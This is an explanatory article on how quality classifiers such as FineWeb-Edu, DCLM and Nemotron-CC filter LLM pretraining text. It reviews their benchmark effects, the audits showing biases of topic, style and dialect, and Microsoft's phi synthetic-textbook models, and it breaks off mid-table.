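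On the held-back pages, the classifier reached an F1 score of 82%. F1 combines precision, the share of kept pages that Llama had rated 3 or higher, with recall, the share of Llama's high-rated pages that the filter kept. If the two were equal, Llama would have rated about 18% of the kept pages below 3. The score measures agreement with Llama's ratings, so it doesn't show whether teachers would agree. The ratings also depend partly on format. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) found in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* that rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia would reverse about 7% of the filter's decisions.

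### Better exam scores, at a cost in everyday text

To test the filter, Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each. Replacing FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC's school science questions. Because guessing among MMLU's four options scores 25%, the filter increased the margin over guessing by half, from 8 points to 12. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on Matrix, the next-best open dataset on that test, needed 300 billion to do about as well.

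The team set the threshold at 3 as a compromise. In short trials, higher thresholds raised scores on knowledge and reasoning but clearly lowered them on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense about everyday situations and physical objects. Hugging Face reports that even a threshold of 3 slightly lowered the HellaSwag score in the 350-billion-token run. The team therefore also released a looser version, which uses a threshold of 2 and contains 5.4 trillion tokens.

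A later comparison shows the same trade-off in larger models. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) trained models with 8 billion parameters on mixtures that differed only in their web text. The model trained with the strict version of FineWeb-Edu scored 48.0 on the harder ARC questions and 70.7 on HellaSwag, while the one trained with the looser version scored 44.7 and 75.4. Both averaged 53.2 over ten tests. A stricter educational filter seems to give models more school knowledge but less knowledge of everyday life, at least at these sizes.

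These are all tests of base models, and none measures tone or moral stance. MMLU includes a few subjects on ethics, but picking the expected answer in an exam is different from volunteering a moral view. The best clues to tone and moral content come from three analyses by Penedo and colleagues of how the filter changed the text.

### More history and politics, less entertainment

Penedo and colleagues took 50,000 documents each from FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, grouped them by similarity, and used a Llama model to label the 100 densest groups. "Education, Learning, Teaching" and "History, Culture, Politics" made up a larger share of FineWeb-Edu than of FineWeb. The groups with a smaller share included "Business, Finance, Law", "Entertainment, Film, Theater" and "Places, Travel, Real Estate".

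Filtering for educational value may increase the amount of moral subject matter in the training text, since history and politics involve war, slavery, religion and rights, while property listings rarely raise moral questions. The topic labels don't show how pages treat these subjects. A timeline of the abolition of slavery, a nationalist history lesson and a civics worksheet could all belong to the same group. The labels also don't separate tone from topic, so a film review and a film encyclopedia would both count as entertainment.

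### Which kinds of writing the models predict well

The second analysis measures something closer to tone. Penedo and colleagues tested how well the FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu models predicted text from Paloma, a collection of test passages from many sources. They used perplexity, which is e raised to the average prediction penalty. A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The table gives some of their results, with percentage changes calculated from them.

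| Test text | FineWeb model | FineWeb-Edu model | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets in African American English | 247 | 575 | +133% |
| Comparison tweets labelled "white" | 99 | 192 | +95% |
| Wikipedia: arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 | +39% |
| Pick-up artist forum | 25.1 | 33.3 | +32% |
| General web crawl | 14.5 | 18.3 | +26% |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 | +25% |
| "Incel" forum | 18.3 | 20.8 | +14% |
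| Books | 22.1 | 24.0 | +8% |
| Wikipedia: philosophy | 14.2 | 12.9 | −9% |
| Wikipedia: religion and belief systems | 12.6 | 11.3 | −10% |
| Academic papers | 12.2 | 10.2 | −16% |
| Wikipedia: natural and physical sciences | 12.9 | 10.5 | −18% |

The FineWeb model also did better on 4chan, an anonymous message board; on Gab, a social network popular with the far right; and on every forum from the "manosphere", a group of online communities that includes the incel and pick-up artist forums above. With educational filtering, perplexity rose about as much on general web text as on Reddit, and less on the incel forum than on either. This fits a general loss of informal and commercial writing better than a targeted loss of abuse.

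The Wikipedia rows help to separate the effect of topic from that of register. Wikipedia's articles on films and physics follow the same neutrality rule and much the same style, yet the filter made the model 39% worse on arts and entertainment and 18% better on the natural sciences, so much of the difference must come from subject matter. On Wikipedia as a whole, the FineWeb-Edu model scored slightly better than the other model on one sample (8.6 against 8.7) and slightly worse on another (12.2 against 12.0). The filter therefore made the model better at school subjects, both in encyclopedic prose and elsewhere, but hardly better at predicting an average encyclopedia article.

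It did improve the fit to Wikipedia's pages on philosophy and religion, which contain much of the encyclopedia's explicit discussion of morality. The model may have learned more about how reference works describe moral and religious views. Some of the gain could also come from training on the test pages, because the team deliberately kept any overlap to see how well each dataset covered each domain.

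The results for tweets are the most worrying. Both groups of tweets became much harder to predict after filtering, and the gap between them widened. Perplexity on African American English tweets was 2.5 times as high as on the comparison tweets before filtering and 3.0 times as high after. Unless later training corrects this, an assistant built on such a model could have a default tone less like the way many of its users write, and might understand them less well.

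Perplexity is also limited as evidence about tone, because on forum posts it measures how well a model continues a register already present in the text, not how often the model adopts that register unprompted. Filtering forum posts out of the training text probably reduces both. Higher perplexity on a misogynistic forum also doesn't show that a model disagrees with the posters, since it can imitate them badly and still produce text that reflects their assumptions.

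Researchers could measure the default directly, and cheaply, by running the fingerprinting study's random-token test on the models that Hugging Face released.

### Kings, pregnancy and dating sites

Penedo and colleagues also looked at which words tend to appear in the same documents as terms for gender, religion and age. They scored the words in a sample of about 10 billion tokens from each dataset using TF-IDF, which is high for words that are common in the chosen documents but rare elsewhere. They then compared related terms, for example to see what sets documents that mention "woman" apart from those that mention "man".

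In unfiltered FineWeb, religious terms often appear alongside dating sites. The word "dating" scores 0.212 in documents that mention "jewish" and 0.192 for "christian", but only 0.009 for "atheist". "Woman" is associated with "love", "dating" and "family", among other words, and "man" with "god", "police" and "good". In FineWeb-Edu, the associations are less about intimacy. "Man" is associated with "god" and slightly with "war", "great" and "king", and "woman" with "pregnancy", "cancer", "mother", "children" and "family".

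The team reasonably considers the new associations fitting for educational text about history and health. But these associations also form a new stereotype, in which men rule and fight while women bear children and fall ill, so filtering for educational value changed the stereotypes in the text without removing them. A page can add to this pattern without containing any moral judgment.

The method counts words that appear in the same document, regardless of what the document says about them. A medical page on maternal deaths and a sermon on a mother's duties would both link "woman" with "children". The counts also describe only the training text. The team didn't ask its models to complete sentences about men and women, so it is unknown how much the models learned the new associations.

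### A classifier trained on helpful answers

FineWeb-Edu's developers defined a good page as one a teacher could use. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, defined it by example and used benchmark scores to choose the examples. They trained a simple classifier, which looks only at a document's words and word pairs, on 200,000 positive examples and 200,000 random web pages. They then kept the 10% of documents that looked most like the positive examples. In the main experiment, they varied the positive examples and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each resulting dataset. The table's average covers 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is equivalent to guessing and 100 is a perfect score.

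| Positive examples | Average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction data and "Explain Like I'm Five" | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia, books and pages shared on Reddit | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Pages shared on Reddit | 34.7 | 25.0 |

Half of the winning examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and responses based partly on the output of OpenAI's models. The rest came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Li and colleagues paired each question with its top-scoring answer. The resulting dataset, DCLM-Baseline, contains 3.8 trillion tokens.

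Using a classifier to select web pages that resemble Wikipedia produced an average score of 35.7, lower than the 38.3 that Li and colleagues give for a model trained without the classifier, apparently with the same settings. They also tried mixing Wikipedia, books, papers, code and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, into web datasets. This raised average scores by 1.4 to 2.2 points for weaker datasets but lowered the average for DCLM-Baseline from 31.1 to 29.9. Adding only the Wikipedia pages that scored highest on their own classifier also lowered the DCLM-Baseline average, from 31.7 to 31.0. These differences are small, and the team couldn't study variation between runs in any depth, but the results give developers little reason to upweight an encyclopedia once they have filtered the web well.

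The choice of examples could affect a model's tone more than the choice to filter. FineWeb-Edu's prompt favours lessons, while the DCLM classifier favours web pages that share vocabulary with chatbot responses and popular forum answers. Such pages are more likely to address the reader as "you" and use an informal, helpful voice. If base models match the tone of their training mix, a DCLM model should by default sound more like an assistant, and a FineWeb-Edu model more like a textbook. Developers describe both datasets as high-quality web text, which hides this difference. No experiment has compared the default tone of the two models.

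Li and colleagues also found that human judgment was a poor guide to useful text. Sixteen AI students and professors rated 499 documents for their value as training data. The filter that agreed best with their ratings produced a model with an average benchmark score of about 28.5, while several filters that agreed less produced models scoring above 31. "Quality" in these datasets therefore means whatever raises scores on a set of benchmarks, not writing that careful readers would find better, fairer or more humane.

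The team ran safety tests on its largest base model. When given prompts designed to elicit toxic text, the model produced toxic continuations 7% of the time, compared with 9% for the base models Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. But it was worse at recognising toxic comments, scoring 0.53 against 0.56 to 0.74 for the others. The filter may explain both results if it removed much of the web's abusive text, since the model would then have seen fewer examples to imitate or learn to recognise. However, the other models differ in training data, amount of training and architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the filter's effect.

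### Combining several ideas of quality

NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC dataset combines the two approaches. Su and colleagues had two other language models rate the same 460,000 pages Hugging Face had used, and trained an educational classifier on each set of ratings. They added the DCLM classifier as a third. Each classifier ranks all the documents and sorts them into 20 buckets of equal size, numbered 0 to 19. A document's final score is the highest bucket any of the three classifiers gives it, so a forum answer that the DCLM classifier ranks highly can score well even if the educational classifiers rank it low.

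The size of the top bucket suggests that the three classifiers agree little. The bucket would hold 5% of the collection if all three picked the same documents, and about 14% (1 − 0.95³) if their choices were unrelated. It holds 12.6% of the tokens. The comparison is rough because the buckets contain equal numbers of documents, while the published figure counts tokens. Still, the classifiers don't seem to detect a single shared property of "quality", so a developer who uses only one is choosing a particular kind of writing.

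To rate each bucket, Su and colleagues continued training a partly trained model with 34% of the text drawn from that bucket, then averaged the model's scores on nine tasks. They used these averages to sort the 20 buckets into five quality levels, so benchmark results again defined quality.

In the comparison of 8-billion-parameter models, the one trained with FineWeb-Edu scored 42.9 on MMLU. The model trained with DCLM scored 53.4, the one with all of Nemotron-CC scored 53.0, and the one with Nemotron-CC's best 1.1 trillion tokens scored 59.0. About half a trillion of those 1.1 trillion tokens are questions and answers written by a language model, so filtering alone doesn't explain the higher score.

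Nemotron-CC also contains about 709 billion tokens of synthetic text in the style of Wikipedia. That is roughly 11% of the full dataset and more than 200 times the size of the Wikipedia text that OpenAI collected for GPT-3. Su and colleagues had a language model produce it by rewriting web pages, both low-quality ones, to clean them up, and high-quality ones. If any web dataset gives a base model an encyclopedic default tone, Nemotron-CC is a good candidate. The rewriting could also change moral content, for example by turning a blogger's first-person condemnation into a detached statement, but the team tested only how it affected capabilities.

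Su and colleagues also point out that FineWeb-Edu contains many near-duplicates. Only about 0.2 trillion of its 1.3 trillion tokens remain after removing them, so an average passage appears six or seven times. Hugging Face had removed duplicates within each snapshot but not between snapshots, because doing both gave worse models. A page that stays online for years can therefore enter the dataset many times. So one pass through FineWeb-Edu upweights text in two ways, by filtering for educational value and by repeating pages that stay online longer.

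More recent projects apply the filters in sequence or mix their outputs. *IMU-1* (2026) describes a small model whose developers ran the FineWeb-Edu classifier on text that had already passed the DCLM filter, and raised the minimum score from 2.75 to 3.2 for the second stage of training. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) reports the best results on general tasks from an equal mix of DCLM text and pages chosen by a stricter educational filter, although each mixture had only one training run. Such a mix keeps more of the general web's writing styles than an educational filter alone.

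### When the effect changes with model size

Hugging Face tested its thresholds on models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and such results don't always hold for larger models. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures whose web text came from FineWeb-Edu, DCLM or the more lightly filtered RefinedWeb. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when FineWeb-Edu replaced RefinedWeb.

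| Type of test | 240 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | +2.1 | +2.5 |
| Common sense | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Word and sentence meaning | +1.0 | −1.3 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | +5.0 | −4.4 |

Educational text improves results in science and slightly worsens them in common sense at both model sizes. It helps the smaller model with sentence inference but hurts the larger one, so a developer who tested only the smaller model would have wrongly expected a gain at the larger size. This reversal persisted, though it was weaker, after Fan and colleagues trained the models further on example instructions.

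The reported size of the reversal may not be reliable. The RefinedWeb mixtures differed in their source of computer code as well as their web text. One of the four inference tests also has only 56 questions. If the four tests count equally, ten more correct answers on that one would raise the group's average by about 4.5 points, nearly the whole effect. The paper also reports large changes in "alignment", meaning how closely a model's confidence tracks its accuracy. For sentence inference, that figure is a correlation across only four tests, so it is probably unstable.

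Li and colleagues offer more reassuring evidence that good datasets for small models tend to be good for larger ones. They compared ten ways of building a dataset at several model sizes. The scores of models with about 400 million parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with those of models with 7 billion, and the correlation rose to 0.98 when the smaller models had 3 billion.

FineWeb-Edu may be a partial exception. In the same paper, it leads RefinedWeb on the 22-task average by 3.2 points at 400 million parameters and by 1.5 at 1 billion, but trails by 1.0 at 7 billion. Training settings could explain the 7-billion result, since another RefinedWeb model of that size scored 2.8 points lower elsewhere in the paper. Still, the trend suggests that the benefit of a strict educational filter on general tasks may fade as models grow.

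The two sets of findings are compatible, because an average over 22 tasks can stay stable while individual skills move in opposite directions. A stylistic habit, such as attributing moral views to other people, is more like an individual skill than the average. If FineWeb-Edu changed the tone of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, that would therefore be weak evidence that it would do the same to a model a hundred times larger, unless researchers found the same change at several sizes in between.

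## Two audits of what quality classifiers reward

Benchmark results show which filtered dataset trains a better model, but not which features of a page earn it a high quality score. To study this, one team ran classifiers on American school newspapers and used each school's location as a rough guide to the writers' backgrounds. Another had a language model rewrite web pages in the style of Wikipedia and compared the classifiers' scores before and after. Neither team trained a language model on the text its classifiers selected, so these audits provide evidence only about the training data.

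### Rebuilding GPT-3's filter

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt the classifier that OpenAI used to filter GPT-3's web text, following OpenAI's description. It is a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word and pair of neighbouring words in a document and converts the total into a probability. The team trained it on 240 million words of reference text and 240 million words from a random sample of Common Crawl. The reference text was one-third Wikipedia, one-third books and one-third web pages that Reddit users had shared, mostly from news sites. A document's quality score is the probability that it came from the reference text. The classifier correctly identified the source of 91.7% of documents it had not trained on.

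The classifier learns whatever separates Wikipedia, books and popular news from an average web page, because nothing in the procedure defines good writing. The difference could be subject matter or tone as easily as accuracy. According to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024), OpenAI also kept some low-scoring pages at random, so a low score made a page less likely to enter GPT-3's training data but didn't exclude it.

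### Scores for school newspapers

School newspapers make a useful test because genre and writers' age stay roughly constant while location varies. Gururangan and colleagues collected 910,000 articles, published between 2010 and 2019, from 1,410 high schools that used the same website template. They matched each school to census and education data for its area.

They first looked at 10,000 opinion pieces to see which features were associated with high scores. On a 100-point scale, a piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and a piece about sport scored 25 points higher than one about food. Doubling the length of a piece added 9 points. Pieces containing a first- or second-person pronoun, such as "I" or "you", scored 5 points lower.

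The pronoun effect is small, but it matters for moral tone. A forum poster who writes "I can't respect people who know how farms work and carry on" would lose points for the "I", while an encyclopedia entry that attributes the same view to "some philosophers" would not. Scores for individual articles also vary widely. An interview in which a graduating student tells younger ones to "turn in your dang work" scored 0.1 out of 100, and a news report on the footballer Colin Kaepernick's advertising campaign for Nike scored 99.

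The team then averaged each school's scores and tested which features of the school and its area predicted the average. The table gives the differences in points for the 968 schools with enough data. It also includes two versions of the analysis that each add another factor.

| Difference between two schools | Main analysis | With students' race added | With 2016 Republican vote share added |
|---|---|---|---|
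| Wholly urban county instead of wholly rural | +6.9 | +7.3 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| All local adults have degrees instead of none | +5.9 | +4.9 | +6.7 |
| Local home values twice as high | +1.0 | +0.7 (not significant) | +0.3 (not significant) |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Public instead of private | +1.5 | +2.0 | +1.7 |

These effects are modest. The main analysis predicts a gap of about 8 points between a school in a wholly urban county where half the adults have degrees and a typical home costs $600,000, and one in a county that is 60% rural, where a fifth of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $150,000. That is slightly less than the gain from doubling an opinion piece's length. All the factors together explain only 14% of the variation between schools.

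The effects of local education and school size hold in all three versions, but the effect of wealth doesn't. The team suggests that the share of Asian students, which was higher where homes cost more, may have absorbed some of the effect of wealth. Vote share is similarly hard to separate from rural location. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the study as showing that such filters favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas, though the evidence is firmest for education.

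The school-level analysis also leaves out topic, length and pronouns. If students at large city schools write more about elections and students at small rural schools write more about school events, topic could account for much of the gap. In that case, the filter would still remove more of the rural students' writing, but a developer could correct much of the imbalance by adjusting the mix of topics.

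### Truth, exam marks and prizes

If the scores measured general quality, they should agree at least roughly with other judgments of quality. Gururangan and colleagues made three such comparisons, and the most troubling concerns accuracy. They scored 9,900 articles from news sources that a fact-checking site rates as reliable and 7,700 from sources it rates as unreliable. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly. One article that falsely claimed Germany was starving unvaccinated people scored 93. It was written like news, and the classifier could not check its claim.

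The classifier's scores were also only weakly related to how well people wrote. Across 12,100 essays from an English exam for non-native speakers, the correlation between the scores and the examiners' marks was 0.12. The scores depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are averaged 74, while those on whether to travel in a group with a guide averaged 5. The team notes that the travel question tends to draw out personal experiences. The classifier also scored Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays below prize-winning nonfiction and novels, and even below a collection of self-published fiction.

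Each of these standards has its own biases, as the team points out, so a mismatch doesn't prove the classifier wrong. But the results make it hard to defend the score as a measure of truth or skill. It seems closer to a measure of how much a text resembles professional, impersonal prose on subjects that newspapers and encyclopedias cover.

### Whose websites the filters remove

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended the same idea beyond school newspapers, an unusual kind of text, to 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page. They used that page to identify the creator's interests and location and, for individuals, their occupation. They then ran six quality filters, including the rebuilt GPT-3 classifier, and four filters that detect English on another page from the same site.

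If a filter's scores were unrelated to who wrote a page, about 10% of any group's pages would be in the top-scoring tenth and about 10% in the bottom tenth. The GPT-3 filter put 38% of news correspondents' pages and 34% of historians' pages in the top tenth, and 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of realtors' pages in the bottom tenth. A classifier trained only on Wikipedia put a third of sopranos' pages in its top tenth and about a fifth of pages by people who call themselves "momma" in its bottom tenth.

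Topic explains much of this, since sopranos write about opera, which Wikipedia covers well, and home inspectors write about roofs and services for sale. Lucy and colleagues found that many topics affected the quality scores more than geography or whether the site belonged to an individual. Pages linked to less prestigious occupations scored lower on all five quality filters that use a trained model, but the relationship was small.

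Two other results are evidence against the idea that filters simply favour high-status sources. The team expected organisations to score higher than individuals, since they can afford editors, but individuals' pages generally scored higher. For nearly every filter, this was still true among pages on the same topic. The team also found no significant relationship between a country's economic output and its pages' scores. English-detection tools gave low scores to pages from Asia, even after allowing for topic, but this is a separate problem from a preference for educational prose, and arose partly because those pages contained foreign names or text in a second language.

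In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 filters on web pages written in African American Language and in the variety of English associated with white Americans. Thirteen were more likely to remove the pages in African American Language. Among the datasets they examined, FineWeb-Edu had the lowest share of such text, at 0.0009% of documents, compared with about 0.03% in a sample of unfiltered FineWeb. This fits the earlier finding that FineWeb-Edu's model predicted tweets in this dialect very badly.

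The counts are rough because the tool that labels the dialect was trained on tweets. When native speakers checked a sample of the labelled texts from another web dataset, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms or the names of rappers. Two of the three filters that didn't disfavour the dialect also used Wikipedia as reference text. A preference for encyclopedic writing therefore doesn't always carry the same social bias, which depends on how the developer builds the classifier.

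### Rewriting pages in Wikipedia's style

Comparing pages by different people can't fully separate style from subject matter. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz came closer by changing the style of each page while trying to hold everything else fixed. They had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, rewrite 100,000 random pages from FineWeb in the style of Wikipedia articles. They told it to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing new, and stay within 10% of the original length.

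They scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two educational classifiers from NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC project. The two NVIDIA classifiers were trained on ratings from different language models.

| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages newly reaching 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nemotron-CC, Mixtral ratings | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
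| Nemotron-CC, Nemotron-4 ratings | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract reports about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, but the detailed results show 6% for FineWeb-Edu and about 7% for the Mixtral version. Even 6% is large relative to the roughly 9% of FineWeb's tokens that the filter keeps. If pages and tokens behave similarly, rewriting the whole web this way could increase the amount that passes by roughly two-thirds. At a stricter threshold of 4, about 1% of the rewritten pages passed the FineWeb-Edu classifier when their originals would not have.

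The team sorted FineWeb pages into 26 domains, such as science and literature, and sampled 20,000 pages from each. In every domain, FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave the rewritten pages a higher average score than the originals. Science pages already had some of the highest scores before rewriting, so the classifier responds to subject matter as well as style.

In one example, a review of chocolate and rose tea that begins "Ok, this is one of the most perfect cups of teas I've had" scored 0.52. Rewritten to say that a user considered the tea "one of the most perfect they have ever had", it scored 2.76, which rounds to 3 and would pass the filter. A worksheet on binary code that already scored 4.17 barely changed.

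The rewriting turned the reviewer's judgment into a report that someone had made it, which is also what Wikipedia's neutrality rule requires for moral opinions. The forum post about meat might become *"A user who gave up meat six years ago expressed a lack of respect for people who continue to eat it."* If its score rose as the tea review's did, the filter would favour a reported moral judgment over the same judgment stated directly. This is an extrapolation, because Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not analyse moral text separately.

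### How much of the effect is style?

Some of the increase could be justified, since the classifier is arguably supposed to respond to presentation. The FineWeb-Edu prompt's criteria include coherence and organisation, and a tidier page may be easier to teach from. But better presentation is hardly enough to make a tea review suitable for a school curriculum.

The audit also has no control rewrite, such as a clear blog post written by Qwen alongside the Wikipedia article. Without one, it can't show whether the classifiers reward encyclopedic style in particular or any polished prose from a language model. The latter is plausible because the classifiers were trained to imitate ratings from language models. Rewriting can also change more than formatting. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), classifiers that guess an author's traits more often predicted an older author,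 and one with stronger moral concerns, after GPT-3.5 had rewritten the text.

To find out whether the problem began with the original ratings, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had master's students apply the FineWeb-Edu prompt to 100 pages, with three students rating each. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points below those of a Llama model. The gap could be quite different on ordinary pages, because the researchers chose pages whose classifier score changed most after rewriting, then balanced the sample across Llama's scores. Still, the result suggests that Llama's scores were too high on the kinds of pages where style matters most, and that the classifier learned this bias from them.

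The style a quality classifier scores highly depends on its reference text. Longer opinion pieces scored higher on the GPT-3 filter, but *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse in a classifier trained to recognise OpenOrca, a set of instructions and answers. OpenOrca's texts are short, so the classifier gave shorter texts higher scores. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) offers a similar explanation for some odd rankings by the DCLM classifier, whose question-and-answer reference text contains little that reads like news.

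The evidence that the classifiers prefer a certain style is therefore fairly strong, although the exact nature of that preference is uncertain. The evidence that they favor writers for their social position is weaker. Scores do vary with writers' backgrounds, but the differences are mostly small, some disappear with other controls, and topic accounts for a good part of them. The teams also studied different classifiers, and outsiders can't simply run FineWeb-Edu's classifier on the school articles, because Gururangan and colleagues did not release them, to protect the student writers' privacy.

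### Why filtering still produces better models

An obvious objection to both audits is that filtering works. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained mainly for German. The version trained on rejected text performed worst. Removing bad pages with simple rules improved performance considerably, and requiring an educational score of at least 2 improved it further. A developer might reasonably accept a classifier that overrates a few tea reviews in exchange for a more capable model.

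However, benchmark scores may make these classifiers look better than they are. *Gaperon* (2025), a project that trained English and French models, hid 35 documents containing benchmark questions in a large web collection and checked where four classifiers ranked them. It concluded that how a classifier is trained can strongly affect how much benchmark material ends up in the training data. It also suggested that FineWeb-Edu's prompt may favour exam-style questions because it asks for text that is useful in school.

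A developer may also be able to get most of the benefit without choosing individual pages. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and comment sections. They measured the share of each topic-format combination in the pages FineWeb-Edu's filter selects, then built a second dataset with the same proportions by picking pages at random within each combination. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on each dataset.

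| Training text | Average on nine benchmarks | Perplexity on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned web text, no quality filter | 51.6 | 12.1 |
| Random pages in FineWeb-Edu's proportions | 53.8 | 12.9 |
| Pages chosen by FineWeb-Edu's filter | 54.2 | 14.7 |

Matching the proportions alone produced 84% of the filter's benchmark gain. Choosing individual pages added the other 16%, but it also caused more than two-thirds of the increase in perplexity. So page selection, the part of the filter that moves a model furthest from ordinary web writing, contributes little to the model's benchmark scores. This doesn't fully separate style from content, because a page's format partly reflects its style. The result also doesn't hold for the DCLM filter, where matching the proportions recovered only 35% of the gain.

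Nait Saada and colleagues offer a different explanation of why filtering works. Developers usually assume that a filter helps by finding web pages similar to the reference text. If so, training on the filtered pages should make a model better at predicting the reference text. The team tested this with 350-million-parameter models and several kinds of reference text. As they made the filter stricter, accuracy on school science questions generally improved. But for most reference sets, predictions of the reference text improved only up to a point and then got worse. With two of the sets, a model trained on strictly filtered text was worse at predicting the reference text than one trained on unfiltered text.

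The reason lies in what the classifier calculates. With equal numbers of training examples from each side, an ideal classifier gives a page this score:

score = frequency in reference text ÷ (frequency in reference text + frequency in web text)

Suppose news summaries make up 10% of both the reference text and the web, so they score 0.5. Worked science problems make up 1% of the reference text but only 0.05% of the web, so they score about 0.95. A strict filter selects the kind of reference text that is rarest on the ordinary web, so it keeps the science problems and drops the news summaries, even though the summaries are ten times as common in the reference text.

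Nait Saada and colleagues argue that this helps because ordinary web text contains so much junk, and that filtering works mainly by removing bad pages. For further evidence, they used the top 20% of a web crawl, as ranked by a classifier trained on OpenOrca, as a new reference set. They then used a second classifier to select the top 1% of the crawl. A model trained on that 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the new reference set. This shows that strictly filtered text can train a better model than the filter's own reference text. But the reference text here was already filtered web pages, so the result doesn't show that filtered web pages would beat an equally large supply of real encyclopedias or textbooks.

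Their explanation also doesn't resolve the social concern. Common web text includes spam and product listings, but also personal blogs and chatty interviews with graduating students. A classifier that lowers a page's score for resembling common web text can remove all of these, and better benchmark scores don't show that removing the blogs helped.

The team also proposed a separate test of whether a score measures quality. If one set of text is better than another, they reason, training on the better set should help a model predict even the worse one. This mostly held when they made text worse by shuffling its words, but not when they used the classifier's scores. Models trained on pages with middling scores predicted both the bottom 30% and the top 5% better than models trained on those groups themselves. The team concludes that the scores track similarity of style or subject, which agrees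 with the rewriting audit.

Many languages have few benchmarks, so developers can't fall back on them. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) extends English classifiers to up to 100 languages. For languages outside the top 20, it tests whether the classifiers score synthetic encyclopedia-like text above web samples, a test that a classifier would pass if it simply rewarded encyclopedic style.

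## The phi models and synthetic textbooks

Developers who want more teaching material than the web contains can generate it with a language model. Microsoft Research popularised this approach in 2023 with phi, a series of small models trained largely on generated textbooks. The report on the second model, phi-1.5, goes beyond benchmarks. It compares how the base model and models trained on web pages continue prompts that invite hateful or violent text, and attributes the difference to the textbooks.

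### Python lessons

The first model, phi-1, wrote only Python code. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Textbooks Are All You Need* that most public code would teach a beginner very little, because many files depend on other files, do little more than set constants, or bury the useful logic in undocumented functions. They guessed that a language model would also learn less from such code, so they built three datasets with the qualities of a good textbook.

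Phi-1 was trained on three datasets. To build the largest, Microsoft researchers had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 code samples by their educational value for someone learning basic coding. They then trained a small classifier on these ratings and used it to filter 35 billion tokens of public code down to about 6 billion. FineWeb-Edu's developers applied nearly the same method to web pages a year later. GPT-3.5 wrote the other two datasets, one with less than 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks and the other with about 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions.

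A plain request for a textbook tends to produce the same concepts again and again with minor changes. The team therefore varied the topic and intended reader of each textbook, and the function name in each exercise. They kept some details of the process secret for commercial reasons. HumanEval, the main test, checks whether a model's Python functions work:

| Training text | Parameters | HumanEval |
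|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered code | 350 million | 12.2% |
| Filtered code | 350 million | 17.7% |
| Filtered code and textbooks | 350 million | 20.1% |
| Filtered code and textbooks | 1.3 billion | 29% |
| The same, followed by the exercises | 1.3 billion | 50.6% |

The exercises brought the largest gain, although they were by far the smallest dataset. Each one asks for a function that matches a short description, as HumanEval problems do, so training on them was partly practice for that benchmark. The textbooks made up at most about a seventh of the pretraining data and added about 2 points to the smaller model's score.

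A published sample from the textbooks opens with "To begin, let us define singular and nonsingular matrices" and goes on to a worked example. The tone is patient and includes the reader, and the content is uncontroversial. With phi-1.5, Microsoft applied the same approach to subjects that are open to dispute.

### From code to common sense

In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) chose 20,000 topics and generated about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like text from them. The text covers science, daily activities and theory of mind (the understanding that other people have their own thoughts and feelings). Samples of web text in the prompts kept the output varied.

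The model has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on 150 billion tokens. Of these, 80% came from the new text, or about six epochs of it, and the rest came from phi-1's data. The only non-synthetic training data was phi-1's 6 billion tokens of filtered code.

To find out what web text would add, the team trained two more models with the same architecture. They trained phi-1.5-web-only on filtered web pages and code, with no synthetic text, and phi-1.5-web on roughly 40% filtered web data, 40% new synthetic text and 20% code data from phi-1. The table also includes Meta's Llama2-7B, which has about five times as many parameters.

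| Test | phi-1.5-web-only | phi-1.5 | phi-1.5-web | Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 60.4 | 73.4 | 74.0 | 69.1 |
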